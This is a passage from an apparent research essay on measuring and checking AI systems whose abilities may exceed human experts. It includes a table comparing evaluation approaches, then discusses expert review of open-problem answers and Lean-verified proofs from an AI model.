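| Weaker supervisor | Yes | Yes, since capable people can still solve and time the items | Only if the supervisor judges proposed answers |
| Construction | Yes | Partly, since people can solve small instances | No, since a program can usually check the answer at once |
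| Games | Exactly for a few pieces, otherwise by the best engine's judgement | Only if games between people and engines connect the ratings | No |
| Open problems | No, though a program can check some proposed answers | Only through guesses of expert time | No |
| Linking | It has to be, or a program has to be able to check it | Yes, if the units carry over | No, unless the solvers also judge answers |

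Only the weaker supervisor offers a ready way to study how hard answers are to check, and the problems it uses are not actually above the second ceiling. For open problems, researchers could record how long experts take to assess an AI system's answer, how often they disagree and how often they give up. Nie and colleagues left 53 of the 144 questions unchecked, partly because assessing such varied answers was beyond their expertise.

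Lean confirmed the formal proofs of all five of GPT-6 Astra's solutions, so mathematicians don't need to look for errors in the reasoning. But Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts have not yet properly digested the proofs and it will take time to judge whether they contain important new ideas.
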